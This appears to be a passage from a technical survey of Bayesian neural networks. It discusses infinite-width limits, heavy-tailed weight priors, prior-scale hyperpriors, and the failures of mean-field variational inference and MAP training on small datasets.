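Infinitely wide networks lose the ability to learn features. At finite width, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, given the input weights, is a sum over hidden units, which training can change by moving those weights. With infinitely many units, the law of large numbers fixes this sum at its prior average, so the data can't influence which inputs the model treats as similar. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, relay the suggestion that finite networks may do better because they adapt their internal representations. Noci and colleagues also report that infinitely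 wide networks perform worse in practice, though they consider the explanation far from complete.

The same averaging causes two smaller losses. At finite width, a network's outputs are uncorrelated under the prior but still dependent, because they share hidden units. In the infinite-width limit they become independent, so data about one output no longer help predict the others. Each output weight also shrinks to zero, so it is impossible to identify what any one hidden unit contributes. The weights shrink because the prior treats all units alike. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (Carter and Sell, 2025) uses a prior whose variances decrease from one unit to the next, so the leading units keep non-zero weights at any width.

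### Depth and heavier tails

At finite width, the output f(x) is not exactly Gaussian. Given the hidden units' outputs, f(x) is Gaussian with variance proportional to the sum of their squares, but that sum varies between draws of the weights. Mixing Gaussians of different variances puts more probability both near zero and far from it than a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. Each further layer adds another random factor to the variance.

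Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved how fast the tails grow. In a network with Gaussian weights and ReLU-like activations, the probability that a unit in layer ℓ exceeds a large value u falls roughly as

exp(−u^(2/ℓ) / K)

for some constant K. The first layer has Gaussian tails, the second has exponential tails, and from the third layer on they are heavier still. The proof tracks the k-th moment of a unit's value. For a Gaussian, the k-th root of this moment grows like √k. A unit in the next layer is a sum of products of Gaussian weights and the previous layer's outputs, so each layer contributes another factor of √k, giving k^(ℓ/2) after ℓ layers. ReLU doesn't change the growth rate, and summing over units doesn't reduce it, because powers of the units' outputs are never negatively correlated.

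Vladimirova and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a network of 100 hidden layers that narrow from 1,000 units to 10. They drew 100,000 sets of weights, and the distributions in layers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 became progressively flatter, as predicted. The result extends to convolutional networks, but it doesn't hold for activations with bounded output, such as tanh, because the distribution of a bounded unit cannot have heavy tails.

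In networks of ordinary width and depth, this effect is small compared with the effect of depth on the variance. Noci and colleagues measure it by the kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for heavier tails, and derive an output kurtosis of 3((m + 5)/m)^(L−1). The table gives the values of their two formulas for unit-variance weights and a squared input norm of 10.

| Hidden layers and width | Output standard deviation | Functions more than 99% sure | Kurtosis |
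|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 22 | 84% | 3.15 |
| 2 layers of 50 | 79 | 95% | 3.63 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 158 | 98% | 3.31 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 1,118 | over 99% | 3.47 |

Going from one hidden layer to three multiplies the standard deviation of the network's output under the prior by 50 and leaves the shape of its distribution close to Gaussian. The shape changes substantially only when the depth is comparable to the width. With 100 units per layer and 50 layers of weights, the kurtosis is about 33, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

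Noci and colleagues suggest choosing the output variance first and then deriving the weight variances from it. If every layer of weights after the first has variance 2/m, the output variance equals the squared input norm in all four rows of the table. This removes the dependence on architecture, but about 15% of the functions still assign more than 99% probability to one class when the squared input norm is 10. It also controls only the size of the output at one input, not how quickly the function changes between inputs.

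### What the data leave untouched

Training replaces this prior with a posterior, but along flat directions the variance stays at its prior value, as the Laplace approximation in the previous section showed. The transition from flat to well-determined directions is gradual. If a unit step along a direction changes the fitted values by j (the square root of the summed squared changes), the posterior variance in that direction is 1/(j²/s² + 1/σ²), where s is the noise standard deviation and σ the prior scale. With a prior scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this is 0.01 for j = 1, 0.5 for j = 0.1 and 0.99 for j = 0.01. A direction with a small but non-zero effect on the training outputs is therefore effectively flat.

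Whether this affects a prediction depends on the new input x′. Let g be the derivatives of the output at x′ with respect to the weights, and g₀ the part of g that lies in flat directions. In the same approximation, the flat directions add σ²‖g₀‖² to the epistemic variance at x′. Directions that only rescale a hidden unit contribute nothing. For directions that change the function at x′, halving the prior scale halves their contribution to the standard deviation, and the training set provides no evidence about which scale is right. These directions can harm predictions when test inputs shift away from the training inputs, as the sampling experiments below show.

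The approximation assumes that the network fits the data well and that its output is nearly linear in the weights around the fitted point. The second assumption is doubtful with a prior as wide as σ = 1, so the sampling evidence in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* matters. The smallest experiment fitted a ReLU network with two hidden units to a linear dataset and separated the posterior samples into flat and non-flat parts, to compare the spread of the flat part with the prior. The ten-million-sample experiment from the previous section used hidden layers of 16 units and 10,000 independent runs on the airfoil dataset (1,503 examples). Another drew 8 million samples with the same hidden layers on the ionosphere dataset (351 examples).

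The close match to the prior held only for the middle layers. In the first and last layers, some weights had posteriors that were tightly concentrated or had several peaks. A much smaller network with one hidden layer, trained on the airfoil data, had posteriors with sharply separate patterns instead of one smooth cloud. A further test was for groups of hidden units whose outputs could be traded against each other without changing the fit. Such groups were more common in larger networks, where they appeared in nearly every posterior sample.

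A weight whose posterior looks like its prior may seem to have learned nothing. The simplest example in the same work shows why this doesn't follow. A linear network with one input and M hidden units computes

f(x) = (w₁₁w₂₁ + … + w₁ₘw₂ₘ) · x

where the sum in brackets, the slope, has M products. Suppose the prior variance of each weight is 1 and the data fix the slope at 1. Each weight then still has mean zero and a variance within a term of order 1/M² of its prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a pair is 1/M. With M = 100, this covariance is 0.01, far too small to notice in a plot of the two weights. Yet the hundred covariances add up to exactly the slope of 1. Under the prior, the slope has a standard deviation of 10. The data have therefore removed all uncertainty about the function, while every individual weight looks as if there had been no data.

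Real networks seem to behave similarly. Two airfoil networks of different sizes both had rich correlations between weights, and the larger one showed no sign of ignoring the data. This judgement is based on plots of the correlation matrices, so it establishes that the data shape the posterior but not that the predictions are calibrated.

The prior's role also differs between the two datasets. The airfoil network has about 950 weights, slightly fewer than its training examples, so many of its flat directions probably come from rescaling and duplicated units, which do not affect predictions. The ionosphere network has about 1,400 weights for roughly 250 training examples, so its prior must also favor some functions over others.

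### Why the choice is hard

An engineer might know that alloy strengths lie between 200 and 900 megapascals and vary smoothly with composition, but this knowledge doesn't translate into a prior on any single weight in the network. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to overparameterization, which obscures the relationship between the weights and the data. Researchers' views range from thinking that weight priors are meaningless to thinking that meaningful ones exist but that the usual Gaussian with one variance for all weights is not among them. The calculations above support a middle position, that a single weight's prior means little but the variances of whole layers clearly affect the size of the outputs.

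It is hard to tell how probable a Gaussian weight prior makes a particular function, because many weight settings give the same function. Reordering 100 hidden units gives about 10^158 equivalent settings. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor gives a continuous family of others. The Gaussian prior assigns equal density to the reordered settings but not to the rescaled ones. The prior probability of a function, or of a small neighbourhood around it, depends on the total over all its equivalent settings, which can't be read off from the prior's standard deviation σ. A prior that treated all rescaled versions alike would be improper, meaning that its total probability would be infinite.

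The same σ also implies different function priors in different architectures, as the table of depths and widths shows. Copying a prior scale of 1 from a study with one hidden layer into a network with three changes the function prior greatly, even though the weight prior is the same. Rescaling the inputs also changes the function prior. In a network without biases, doubling all the inputs doubles every output, so recording the same data in centimetres instead of metres changes the prior unless the modeller standardises the inputs.

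A few examples provide little evidence about the scale, although data could in principle settle it. The priors with output standard deviations of 22 and 2.2 both give a first label a probability of exactly 50%, so that label cannot distinguish between them. The probability that three labels at the same input agree is 95% under the wide prior and 58% under the narrow one. Agreement therefore favours the wide prior by a factor of only 1.6, yet the two priors then give probabilities of 99% and 85% that the next label is the same. If the training inputs are so different that their outputs are independent under the prior, any n labels have probability 2⁻ⁿ under both priors and provide no evidence about the scale. Labels are informative only at similar inputs, and mostly when they disagree. Two conflicting labels at one input favour the narrow prior by a factor of about 8.

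A validation set held out from a small dataset has the same limits as the small test sets described in the first section, and holding it out leaves even fewer examples for training.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of prior matters less than this implies. Cheng and colleagues found that the inference method and the temperature usually affected performance more, and more consistently, than the choice among simple families of weight priors. However, they kept each family's settings fixed, so they did not test the prior scale, and they warn against concluding that priors are unimportant.

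### A hyperprior on the scale

One can also choose a prior without knowing which functions are plausible, by limiting the worst-case expected error of the estimates. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) applies this idea to estimating p unknown numbers θ, each measured once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting the measurements unchanged has an expected loss of p whatever θ is, and no method has a lower worst case. A method is therefore called minimax if its expected loss never exceeds p. The prior on θ is the distribution of the p outputs of a random ReLU network at one fixed input.

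Given its hidden units, such a network has Gaussian outputs with a common variance V, which varies from draw to draw. The Bayesian estimate shrinks every measurement towards zero by multiplying it by the posterior average of V/(1 + V). With a single layer of weights, V is constant, and the estimate can shrink the measurements too much when the true values are large. For example, if V = 1, the estimate halves every measurement. With five measurements (p = 5) whose true values are all 10, the expected loss is about 126, compared with 5 if the measurements are left unchanged.

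In deeper networks V is random, so large measurements are evidence of a large V and the estimate shrinks them less. With d layers of weights and fixed prior variances, the prior's tails fall off as exp(−c r^(2/d)) at distance r from zero, the same exponent that Vladimirova and colleagues found. Very large values of V are therefore too rare under the prior, and the estimate still shrinks strong signals too much. Coulson and Wells prove that the method is not minimax for any fixed depth and width when p is at least 3. With more layers, the excess shrinkage begins at larger signals, while adding units changes only the constants.

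Their remedy is a hyperprior, which is a prior on the scale of the prior. They give the overall output variance, W, a beta-prime distribution with a tail that falls off as a power of w:

P(W > w) = (1 + w)^(−(p/2 − 2))

For p = 5, the median of W is 3, but W has a 10% chance of exceeding 99 and a 1% chance of exceeding 9,999. The model can therefore fit large measurements with a large variance and leave them almost unchanged. For p of 5 or more, the resulting method is minimax and also admissible, which means that no other method does at least as well for every value of θ and better for some. Coulson and Wells prove similar guarantees for predicting new measurements, where the loss is how much the expected NLL exceeds that of a forecaster who knows θ.

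Coulson and Wells also simulated networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and unit-variance weights. At p = 5, the expected loss under the hyperprior was well below 5 when the true values were near zero, then rose to 5 and stayed there as they grew. With fixed variances, it was noticeably above 5 for large true values, although Coulson and Wells attribute part of an earlier excess to numerical error. At p = 50 and p = 100, the excess was much smaller relative to the total loss. They also tested the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed prior for problems in which most of the unknowns are zero. It could beat the hyperprior when few unknowns were non-zero, but when all of them were non-zero, its expected loss reached about 66 at p = 50 and 130 at p = 100.

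This result is useful for small datasets because it shows that a fixed scale can fail badly when the truth is larger than the modeller expected, while a distribution over scales lets the data correct it. The guarantee is for squared error and NLL, and does not directly apply to the coverage of intervals. The setting is also much easier than a real network's, because every unknown has its own measurement and there are no flat directions. The hyperprior was chosen to secure the worst case rather than to describe plausible scales. At p = 50, its median output variance is only 0.03, so it would be calibrated on average only if real problems happened to have such small outputs.

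## Mathematical results on mean-field variational inference and MAP training

Exact inference leaves the variance along flat directions at its prior value. Mean-field VI and MAP training take much less computation, but neither does this. Mean-field VI understates the uncertainty of individual weights, as its reputation suggests, but its predictions can be either too certain or too uncertain. At inputs that resemble the training examples, they can be far too uncertain.

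### Individual weights

Mean-field VI minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), the average of log q minus the log posterior over weights drawn from q. This average becomes very large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but increases little if q misses regions that the posterior covers. When the posterior strongly correlates two weights, it is a long thin ridge, and a q with independent weights has to fit within the ridge's narrow width.

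Suppose a laboratory models alloy strength as a linear function of two additives, and has always raised or lowered both by the same amount. The prior on each weight has precision 1, the noise variance is 1, and the 99 training inputs all have length 1 and lie along the diagonal on which the additives change together. The data determine the combined effect of the additives but not their separate effects. The posterior precision is 100 along the diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it, so the variances are 0.01 and 1. The marginal variance of each weight is 0.505. Mean-field VI estimates it as 0.020, which makes the standard deviation about a fifth of the correct value.

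Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, explain this gap for Bayesian linear regression. If the exact posterior has covariance Σ, the best mean-field Gaussian has the same mean, and the part of the divergence that depends on its variances dₚ is

½ Σₚ [dₚ (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ − log dₚ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/dₚ = (Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the precisions along the posterior's principal directions, so dₚ is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances in those directions. The exact variance of the weight is their arithmetic mean with the same weighting. A harmonic mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the mean-field variance of a weight never exceeds its exact variance. In the example, the mean-field variance is 0.020, the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 1, and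 the exact variance is 0.505, their arithmetic mean.

### Predictions at the training inputs

A prediction at input x has epistemic variance xᵀΣx. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, this variance averages to the sum of the weight variances, tr Σ. Mean-field VI underestimates this sum, so its predictions are overconfident on average for such inputs.

Training inputs usually favour some directions over others. With N inputs as the rows of X, noise variance s² and prior precision α, the posterior precision is Σ⁻¹ = XᵀX/s² + αI. One can solve this for XᵀX and compute the average predictive variance at the training inputs:

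- exact posterior: (s²/N)(P − α tr Σ)
- mean-field VI: (s²/N)(P − α tr S)

Here P is the number of weights and S is the diagonal matrix of the dₚ. P appears in both lines because tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) and tr(Σ⁻¹S) both equal P, the latter because each dₚ(Σ⁻¹)ₚₚ is 1. Since tr S is never larger than tr Σ, the mean-field variance at the training inputs is never too small on average. Mean-field VI is therefore underconfident at these inputs, even though the same inequality makes it overconfident when averaged over inputs from all directions.

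Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the posterior, is exactly 1. In the two-additive example, the ratios are 1.98 along the diagonal and 0.02 across it. A network with thousands of slightly overconfident directions must therefore be very underconfident in a few others. With the usual prior, which gives every weight the same variance, the underconfident directions include the one in which the training inputs vary most.

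The theorem covers the training inputs and new inputs with the same covariance. On a small dataset, new inputs may not meet this condition even if they come from the same population. For example, with 50 training examples whose inputs have 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, a new input is nearly orthogonal to all 50 training inputs. Mean-field VI is then overconfident at new inputs and underconfident at the training inputs.

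### More weights, the same information

The error at the training inputs can grow with the number of weights. Suppose there are P additives instead of two, they still always change together, and the data still contribute a precision of 99 along the diagonal. Each diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is then 1 + 99/P, so the mean-field variance is P/(P + 99) in every direction. The last two columns of the table give the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a new measurement at an input of length 1, averaged over the prior.

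| Weights | Input direction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | MAP variance | Mean-field coverage | MAP coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0 | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| 2 | Orthogonal | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 1,024 | Along the data | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0 | 99.3% | 94.9% |
| 1,024 | Orthogonal | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 94.5% | 83.4% |

With two weights, mean-field VI is almost as confident as MAP training in both directions. With 1,024 weights, its variance stays close to the prior's, even along the data. This is because one precise measurement of the weights' sum is spread over all of them, which adds a precision of only 0.1 to each.

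Odgers and colleagues claim in Proposition 5.1 that the mean-field predictive variance tends to the prior variance as P grows, but this limit doesn't follow from their set-up as stated. Their inputs are x = ε·(1, …, 1), where ε is a random number whose distribution doesn't depend on P. The squared length of such an input is Pε², so the information along (1, …, 1) grows in proportion to P. Each diagonal entry of the posterior precision is α + Σε²/s², and the mean-field variance of each weight is the inverse of this for every P. The proof in their Appendix A.7 drops a term 1/(Pδ), where δ is the exact variance along the data. That term vanishes only if δ shrinks more slowly than 1/P, but in their set-up δ shrinks in proportion to 1/P.

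The proposition holds if the total information stays fixed as P grows, as in the table. It also holds for the original inputs if the prior variance of each weight shrinks like 1/P, because the function prior then stays the same and the data add less to each weight's precision, relative to the prior, as P grows. The limit is relevant to wide networks because they use this scaling to keep their function prior stable. Without either condition, mean-field VI still overstates the variance along the data by a growing factor, but its variance stays well below the prior's. For example, if the information is 99 at two weights and grows in proportion to P, the mean-field variance at 1,024 weights is still 0.020, about 1,000 times the exact value.

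### When MAP training has the smaller error

In linear regression, MAP training, mean-field VI and the exact posterior all give the same mean prediction. MAP training has zero epistemic variance everywhere, so its error in the variance equals the exact variance. This error is smaller than that of mean-field VI wherever the mean-field variance is more than twice the exact variance. In the example, this happens along the data when the model has three or more weights. In orthogonal directions, MAP training always has the larger error.

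How much this error matters depends on the noise. At the training inputs, the exact epistemic variance averages (s²/N)(P − α tr Σ). The term in brackets is the sum over all directions of B, the data's share of the posterior precision, so it is roughly the number of directions the data have determined. In the example it is 0.99 for 99 measurements, so the missing variance is 1% of the noise variance and MAP coverage is 94.9%. If a flexible model instead uses 50 measurements to determine 40 directions, the missing variance is 80% of the noise variance, and MAP intervals cover about 86% of new measurements at a typical training input. The mean-field formula replaces tr Σ with tr S, which makes the term about 90 at 1,024 weights, although the data have determined only about one direction.

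MAP training is therefore the safer approximation when the data determine only a few directions, each direction has many examples, and new inputs resemble the old ones, but it is worse when new inputs vary in directions that the data never covered.

### Temperature as a correction

In linear regression, a temperature T multiplies every mean-field variance by T without changing the means, so at any given input some temperature makes the prediction match that of the exact posterior. For inputs along the data, the matching temperature is 0.5 with two weights and 0.011 with 1,024. In orthogonal directions it is 50 with two weights and 1.1 with 1,024, so no single temperature matches the exact prediction at every input.

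Odgers and colleagues simulated this problem 10,000 times with two weights and with 1,024, and measured the NLL on new data. For inputs in the direction of the training data, a cold posterior was better at both sizes, and with 1,024 weights, mean-field VI at T = 1 did far worse than MAP training. For inputs orthogonal to the training data, a temperature above 1 helped with two weights, and a temperature of about 1 was best with 1,024. They offer this as one explanation of the cold posterior effect, since the effect occurs here even when the prior and likelihood are correct. It can't explain the effect in networks whose weights are sampled from the posterior, because sampling doesn't assume that the weights are independent.

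They also fitted the sinc function, a wave-shaped curve, as a weighted sum of 16 or 1,024 fixed bumps. The exact posterior was nearly the same in both cases, but the mean-field intervals were close to it with 16 bumps and much too wide with 1,024. On regression datasets from the public UCI repository, they used 500 bumps and chose the noise, the prior precision and the width of the bumps by maximising the marginal likelihood. They made out-of-distribution test sets by sorting the data on one feature and cutting off part of the range. Across 15 random splits and several measures of distance between distributions, the temperature that brought mean-field VI closest to the exact posterior was below 1 on training and in-distribution inputs. It was always higher on out-of-distribution inputs, and often above 1. These experiments measure the error of the approximation, but not whether the exact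 posterior was calibrated against the outcomes.

The evidence for networks is more limited. Odgers and colleagues used a mean-field optimiser called IVON to train two networks of depth 2, with widths of 16 and 512, on a sine curve with one input. The average predictions of both followed the data reasonably well, but the width-512 network had much wider intervals where it had data. There was no exact posterior for comparison, so the wider intervals could in principle come from the model rather than the mean-field approximation, although the linear theory predicts that the approximation causes them.

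### Uncertainty between clusters of data

The opposite error appears in gaps between groups of training examples. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. Take two points p and q on a line through the origin, one on each side of it. (On a line parallel to an input axis, the point where that input is zero can take the place of the origin.) At any point r between p and q that is closer to the origin than both of them,

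Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the epistemic standard deviation is 10 megapascals at two clusters of alloys on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, it cannot exceed 14 megapascals anywhere between them, however wide the gap. This bound holds for every distribution in the mean-field family, so changing the prior, optimiser or training objective cannot remove it.

The proof splits the output variance into two parts. The first is the variance for fixed input weights, which is the sum over hidden units of Var(vⱼ) · max(0, aⱼ)², plus the variance of the output bias, where vⱼ is the output weight and aⱼ is a linear function of the input. Each term is convex in the input, so the sum is too, and between any two inputs it can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. The second part, which comes from the input weights, is not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that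 it obeys similar restrictions. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that cancel variance near the data but not in the gap, and the mean-field assumption removes those terms.

They tested whether the exact posterior has the same limitation, using a network with 50 hidden units and a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters. HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process agreed almost perfectly, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field VI was as confident between the clusters as next to the data. An earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that a linearised Laplace approximation did far better than mean-field VI in such gaps. It also pointed out that the standard splits of the UCI datasets do not adequately test for this problem, so good average scores on them are weak evidence that a method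 handles gaps well.

Networks with two hidden layers avoid this limit in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, with enough units in these networks, a mean-field distribution can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function at once. Their construction uses two units in the second hidden layer, one for the mean and one for the standard deviation. A single random output weight multiplies the standard deviation.

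However, a mean-field distribution with suitable uncertainty may exist but not maximise the ELBO. Foong and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth and compared their standard deviations with those of the infinite-width Gaussian process at 300 points on the line through the two clusters. Mean-field VI was often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding layers did not help. When they started the optimisation from a mean-field distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. The overconfidence is therefore at least partly due to the objective.

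This can hurt predictions on small datasets. In active learning, a model repeatedly chooses the example it is most uncertain about, and someone then labels it. Foong and colleagues started from five examples of a 14-feature ship propulsion dataset and let each model choose 50 more. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process reached a test error of 0.04, versus 0.12 with random examples. Mean-field VI reached 0.94 with its own choices and 0.15 with random ones, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. It kept choosing examples far from the origin and missed whole clusters in between. With four hidden layers, its own choices were about as good as random ones (0.31 and 0.32).

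### The reply for deep networks

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deep networks. A deep linear network computes a product of weight matrices. Even if the entries of each matrix are independent, the entries of a product of three or more can all be correlated. A deep network with independent weights can therefore represent some of the distributions that a shallow network needs correlated weights to represent. They extend part of this argument to networks with piecewise-linear units. They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match the exact predictive distribution at each input as closely as desired, if it is wide enough.

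They checked whether the weights in real posteriors become closer to independent with depth. Using HMC, they sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights, trained on 500 points in two classes, and fitted two Gaussians to a single peak, one with all correlations and one with none. Ignoring the correlations made the fit much worse with one hidden layer, but the difference shrank as layers were added. The deepest results are less reliable, since the accuracy of the sampled ReLU networks fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten. On the Iris dataset, with 100 training examples, a variational Gaussian with correlations within each layer beat mean-field VI with one hidden layer but not with more. This comparison used the ten best of 100 training runs, because some deeper runs failed.

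At ImageNet scale, the evidence is mixed on whether modelling correlations between weights improves calibration. In one method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, including correlations left accuracy about the same but lowered ECE from 0.057 to 0.028 on one architecture and from 0.046 to 0.020 on another. In a comparison of two other methods, the mean-field one had the lower ECE, at 0.029 against 0.080 for the one with correlations.

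Farquhar and colleagues point out several limits of the theorem about gaps. It bounds the variance of a classifier's raw outputs, not of its decisions. It covers only particular lines, so shifting the inputs changes where it applies. In ten dimensions, the corresponding bound for a whole region adds up the variances at 1,024 corners, so uncertainty inside the region can still be large. They also object that the largest experiment by Foong and colleagues used only 55 training points and small networks.

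Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that mean-field VI does not do particularly well on small regression tasks, and they recommend it for large problems, especially classification. They also say that the distributions in their existence proof may have very low ELBOs, so training might not find them. They showed that a network with three hidden layers can express uncertainty in a gap in the data, but they used 1,500 training points, a single run and a temperature of 65, which they selected from a range of 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data. Even then, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats, the network showed less uncertainty there than HMC. The two groups' theorems are compatible, but the experiments by Foong and colleagues are more relevant to small datasets, such as one with 55 training points.

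### Wide networks that return to the prior

Mean-field VI can also fail to learn the average prediction. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) considers networks of any depth whose activation function is odd, meaning that it changes sign with its input, as tanh does. The analysis assumes Gaussian noise, standard Gaussian weight priors, and layer sums divided by √M, where M is the width. For any fixed dataset, the predictive distribution of the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior predictive distribution as M grows. The exact posterior converges to that of a Gaussian process, which does learn from the data.

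A linear network with one input shows the reason. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√M)(u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) · x

and for large M the slope has approximately a standard Gaussian prior. Suppose the data measure the slope as 1 with a precision of 99. The exact posterior then has a mean of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01. If all weights are independent, the mean slope can differ from zero only if the means of both the u's and the v's move away from zero. The smallest KL penalty for a mean slope of μ is μ√M. The gain in expected log-likelihood is 99(μ − μ²/2). Keeping the weight variances at their prior values, which is nearly optimal for wide networks, the best compromise is μ = 1 − √M/99. With 2,500 hidden units the mean slope is about 0.5, and from 9,801 units upwards it is zero.

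Correlated weights can achieve the same result with little penalty. If each uⱼ and vⱼ have a correlation of 1/√M, the mean slope is 1 and the total penalty is about ½ at any width. The linear network in the previous section carried its information in many tiny correlations of this kind, all of which mean-field VI excludes.

MAP training with the same prior has the same problem, because its weight decay is the same sum of squares. The most probable slope is also 1 − √M/99. Above 9,801 units, both methods wrongly predict a slope of zero, but MAP training gives no epistemic uncertainty, whereas mean-field VI gives a variance close to 1. Tuning the weight decay on validation data avoids this, since a weaker penalty amounts to a wider weight prior.

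In the general proof, the distance between the mean-field and prior predictions is at most a constant times a power of the KL penalty, divided by √M. The KL penalty of the best approximation has an upper limit that doesn't depend on M, because that approximation's ELBO must be at least as high as the prior's. As M grows, the predictions at the training inputs therefore approach the prior's, so the gain in data fit disappears and the penalty must also go to zero.

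If the number of examples N also grows, the mean and variance still converge to their prior values as long as N^(L+1)/M goes to zero, where L is the number of hidden layers and M is the width. With one hidden layer, the width has to grow faster than the square of the number of examples. A network of a given width is therefore closer to this limit when data are scarce. The bounds are too loose to give a useful threshold at ordinary widths, but the effect appears at much smaller widths than they require. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width exceeded 1,000. On two real regression datasets and several synthetic ones, the test error of tanh networks increased with width.

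The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU. A ReLU unit has a positive average output, so shifting every output weight slightly, for a total penalty of ½, is enough to change the average function. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the best ReLU approximation stays away from the prior at any width. On ordinary datasets, ReLU networks also fitted the data worse as they became wider, but it was unclear whether they were returning to the prior.

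### Hidden units that drop out

At moderate widths, the same penalty can disable some hidden units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, used mean-field VI to train a tanh network with 50 hidden units on the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 examples and 13 features. In 39 of the units, the posterior of the output weight was concentrated near zero and the posteriors of all the incoming weights had reverted to the prior.

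The KL formula from the first section explains why this improves the objective. With a prior scale of 1, holding an output weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 4.1 to the KL term. The unit then has no effect on the output, so its 13 incoming weights and its offset can stay at the prior and add nothing. An active unit also needs informative incoming weights, and narrowing these 14 parameters to half their prior standard deviation would add about 4.5, not counting the output weight. Leaving the output weight at the prior would also add nothing to the KL term, but it would introduce random variation into every prediction and reduce the data fit.

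To test whether mean-field VI removes units because of poor optimisation, Trippe and Turner generated 5, 25 and 100 observations from a network with weights drawn from the prior, and started VI at the true weights. It still removed many units, and removed more when there were fewer observations. The fitted functions consisted of a few steps, one for each remaining unit. With five observations, a correct posterior would be very uncertain about most output weights, so the approximation should not concentrate them near zero.

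Trippe and Turner compared mean-field VI with a version that fixes all weight variances at one tuned value, so that it can't remove units, and with a more flexible Gaussian that includes correlations within each layer. The correlated version could in principle reach the highest ELBO, but it had the worst test log-likelihood of the three on most of six small datasets. The version with fixed variances did best most consistently. A higher ELBO therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, although the correlated version's training was noisier, which may explain part of its poor result.

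### Choosing the prior scale by the ELBO

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so one can maximise it over the prior scale as well as over q. This would choose the prior without a validation set, which is useful when data are scarce. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2026) analyses why this method works badly when the number of weights D far exceeds the number of examples N. Its q is even simpler than that of mean-field VI, because all weights share a single variance v.

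For a given q, the best prior variance has a closed form. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, derived it by setting the derivative of the KL term to zero. For an independent Gaussian prior it is

σ² = v + ‖m‖²/D

where m is the distance of q's mean from the prior's mean. The prior variance simply becomes the average squared distance of the weights from the centre of the prior. Substituting it back leaves a penalty of

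(D/2) · log(1 + ‖m‖²/(Dv))

On 1,000 labelled images in ten equally common classes, a network with all weights at zero gives every class 10%, for a log-likelihood of −1,000 · log 10, or about −2,303. Setting q equal to a prior centred at zero with a scale close to zero achieves this with no penalty. Perfect predictions would have a log-likelihood of zero, so no q with a penalty above 2,303 can have the highest ELBO. With a million weights, this limits the average squared mean to less than 0.5% of the variance v. The typical weight must therefore have a mean below about 7% of its standard deviation, and most networks can't predict well under that much noise.

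Harvey and colleagues solve for v exactly in regression on D random features, scaled so that the length of each input's feature vector stays roughly fixed. With a prior variance of 1, v is D/(D + t), where t is the total information in the data. This goes to 1 as D grows, and t = 99 gives the mean-field variance in the table above. They found the same effect in a network with more than a million weights and 1,000 training images, where the ELBO was higher for a fit with 28.6% test accuracy than for one with 87.3%.

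The bias also exists in small models. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, fitted a linear regression with 12 weights, for which the right prior scale was 0.155. A variational Gaussian with all correlations recovered this value, but mean-field VI chose 0.092. The gap between log p(D) and the ELBO is the divergence of q from the posterior, which depends on the prior scale. A narrow prior makes the posterior more like the prior, with nearly independent weights. This shrinks the gap, which can raise the ELBO even if log p(D) does not increase. When there are few measurements, priors that are too narrow also damage coverage the most.

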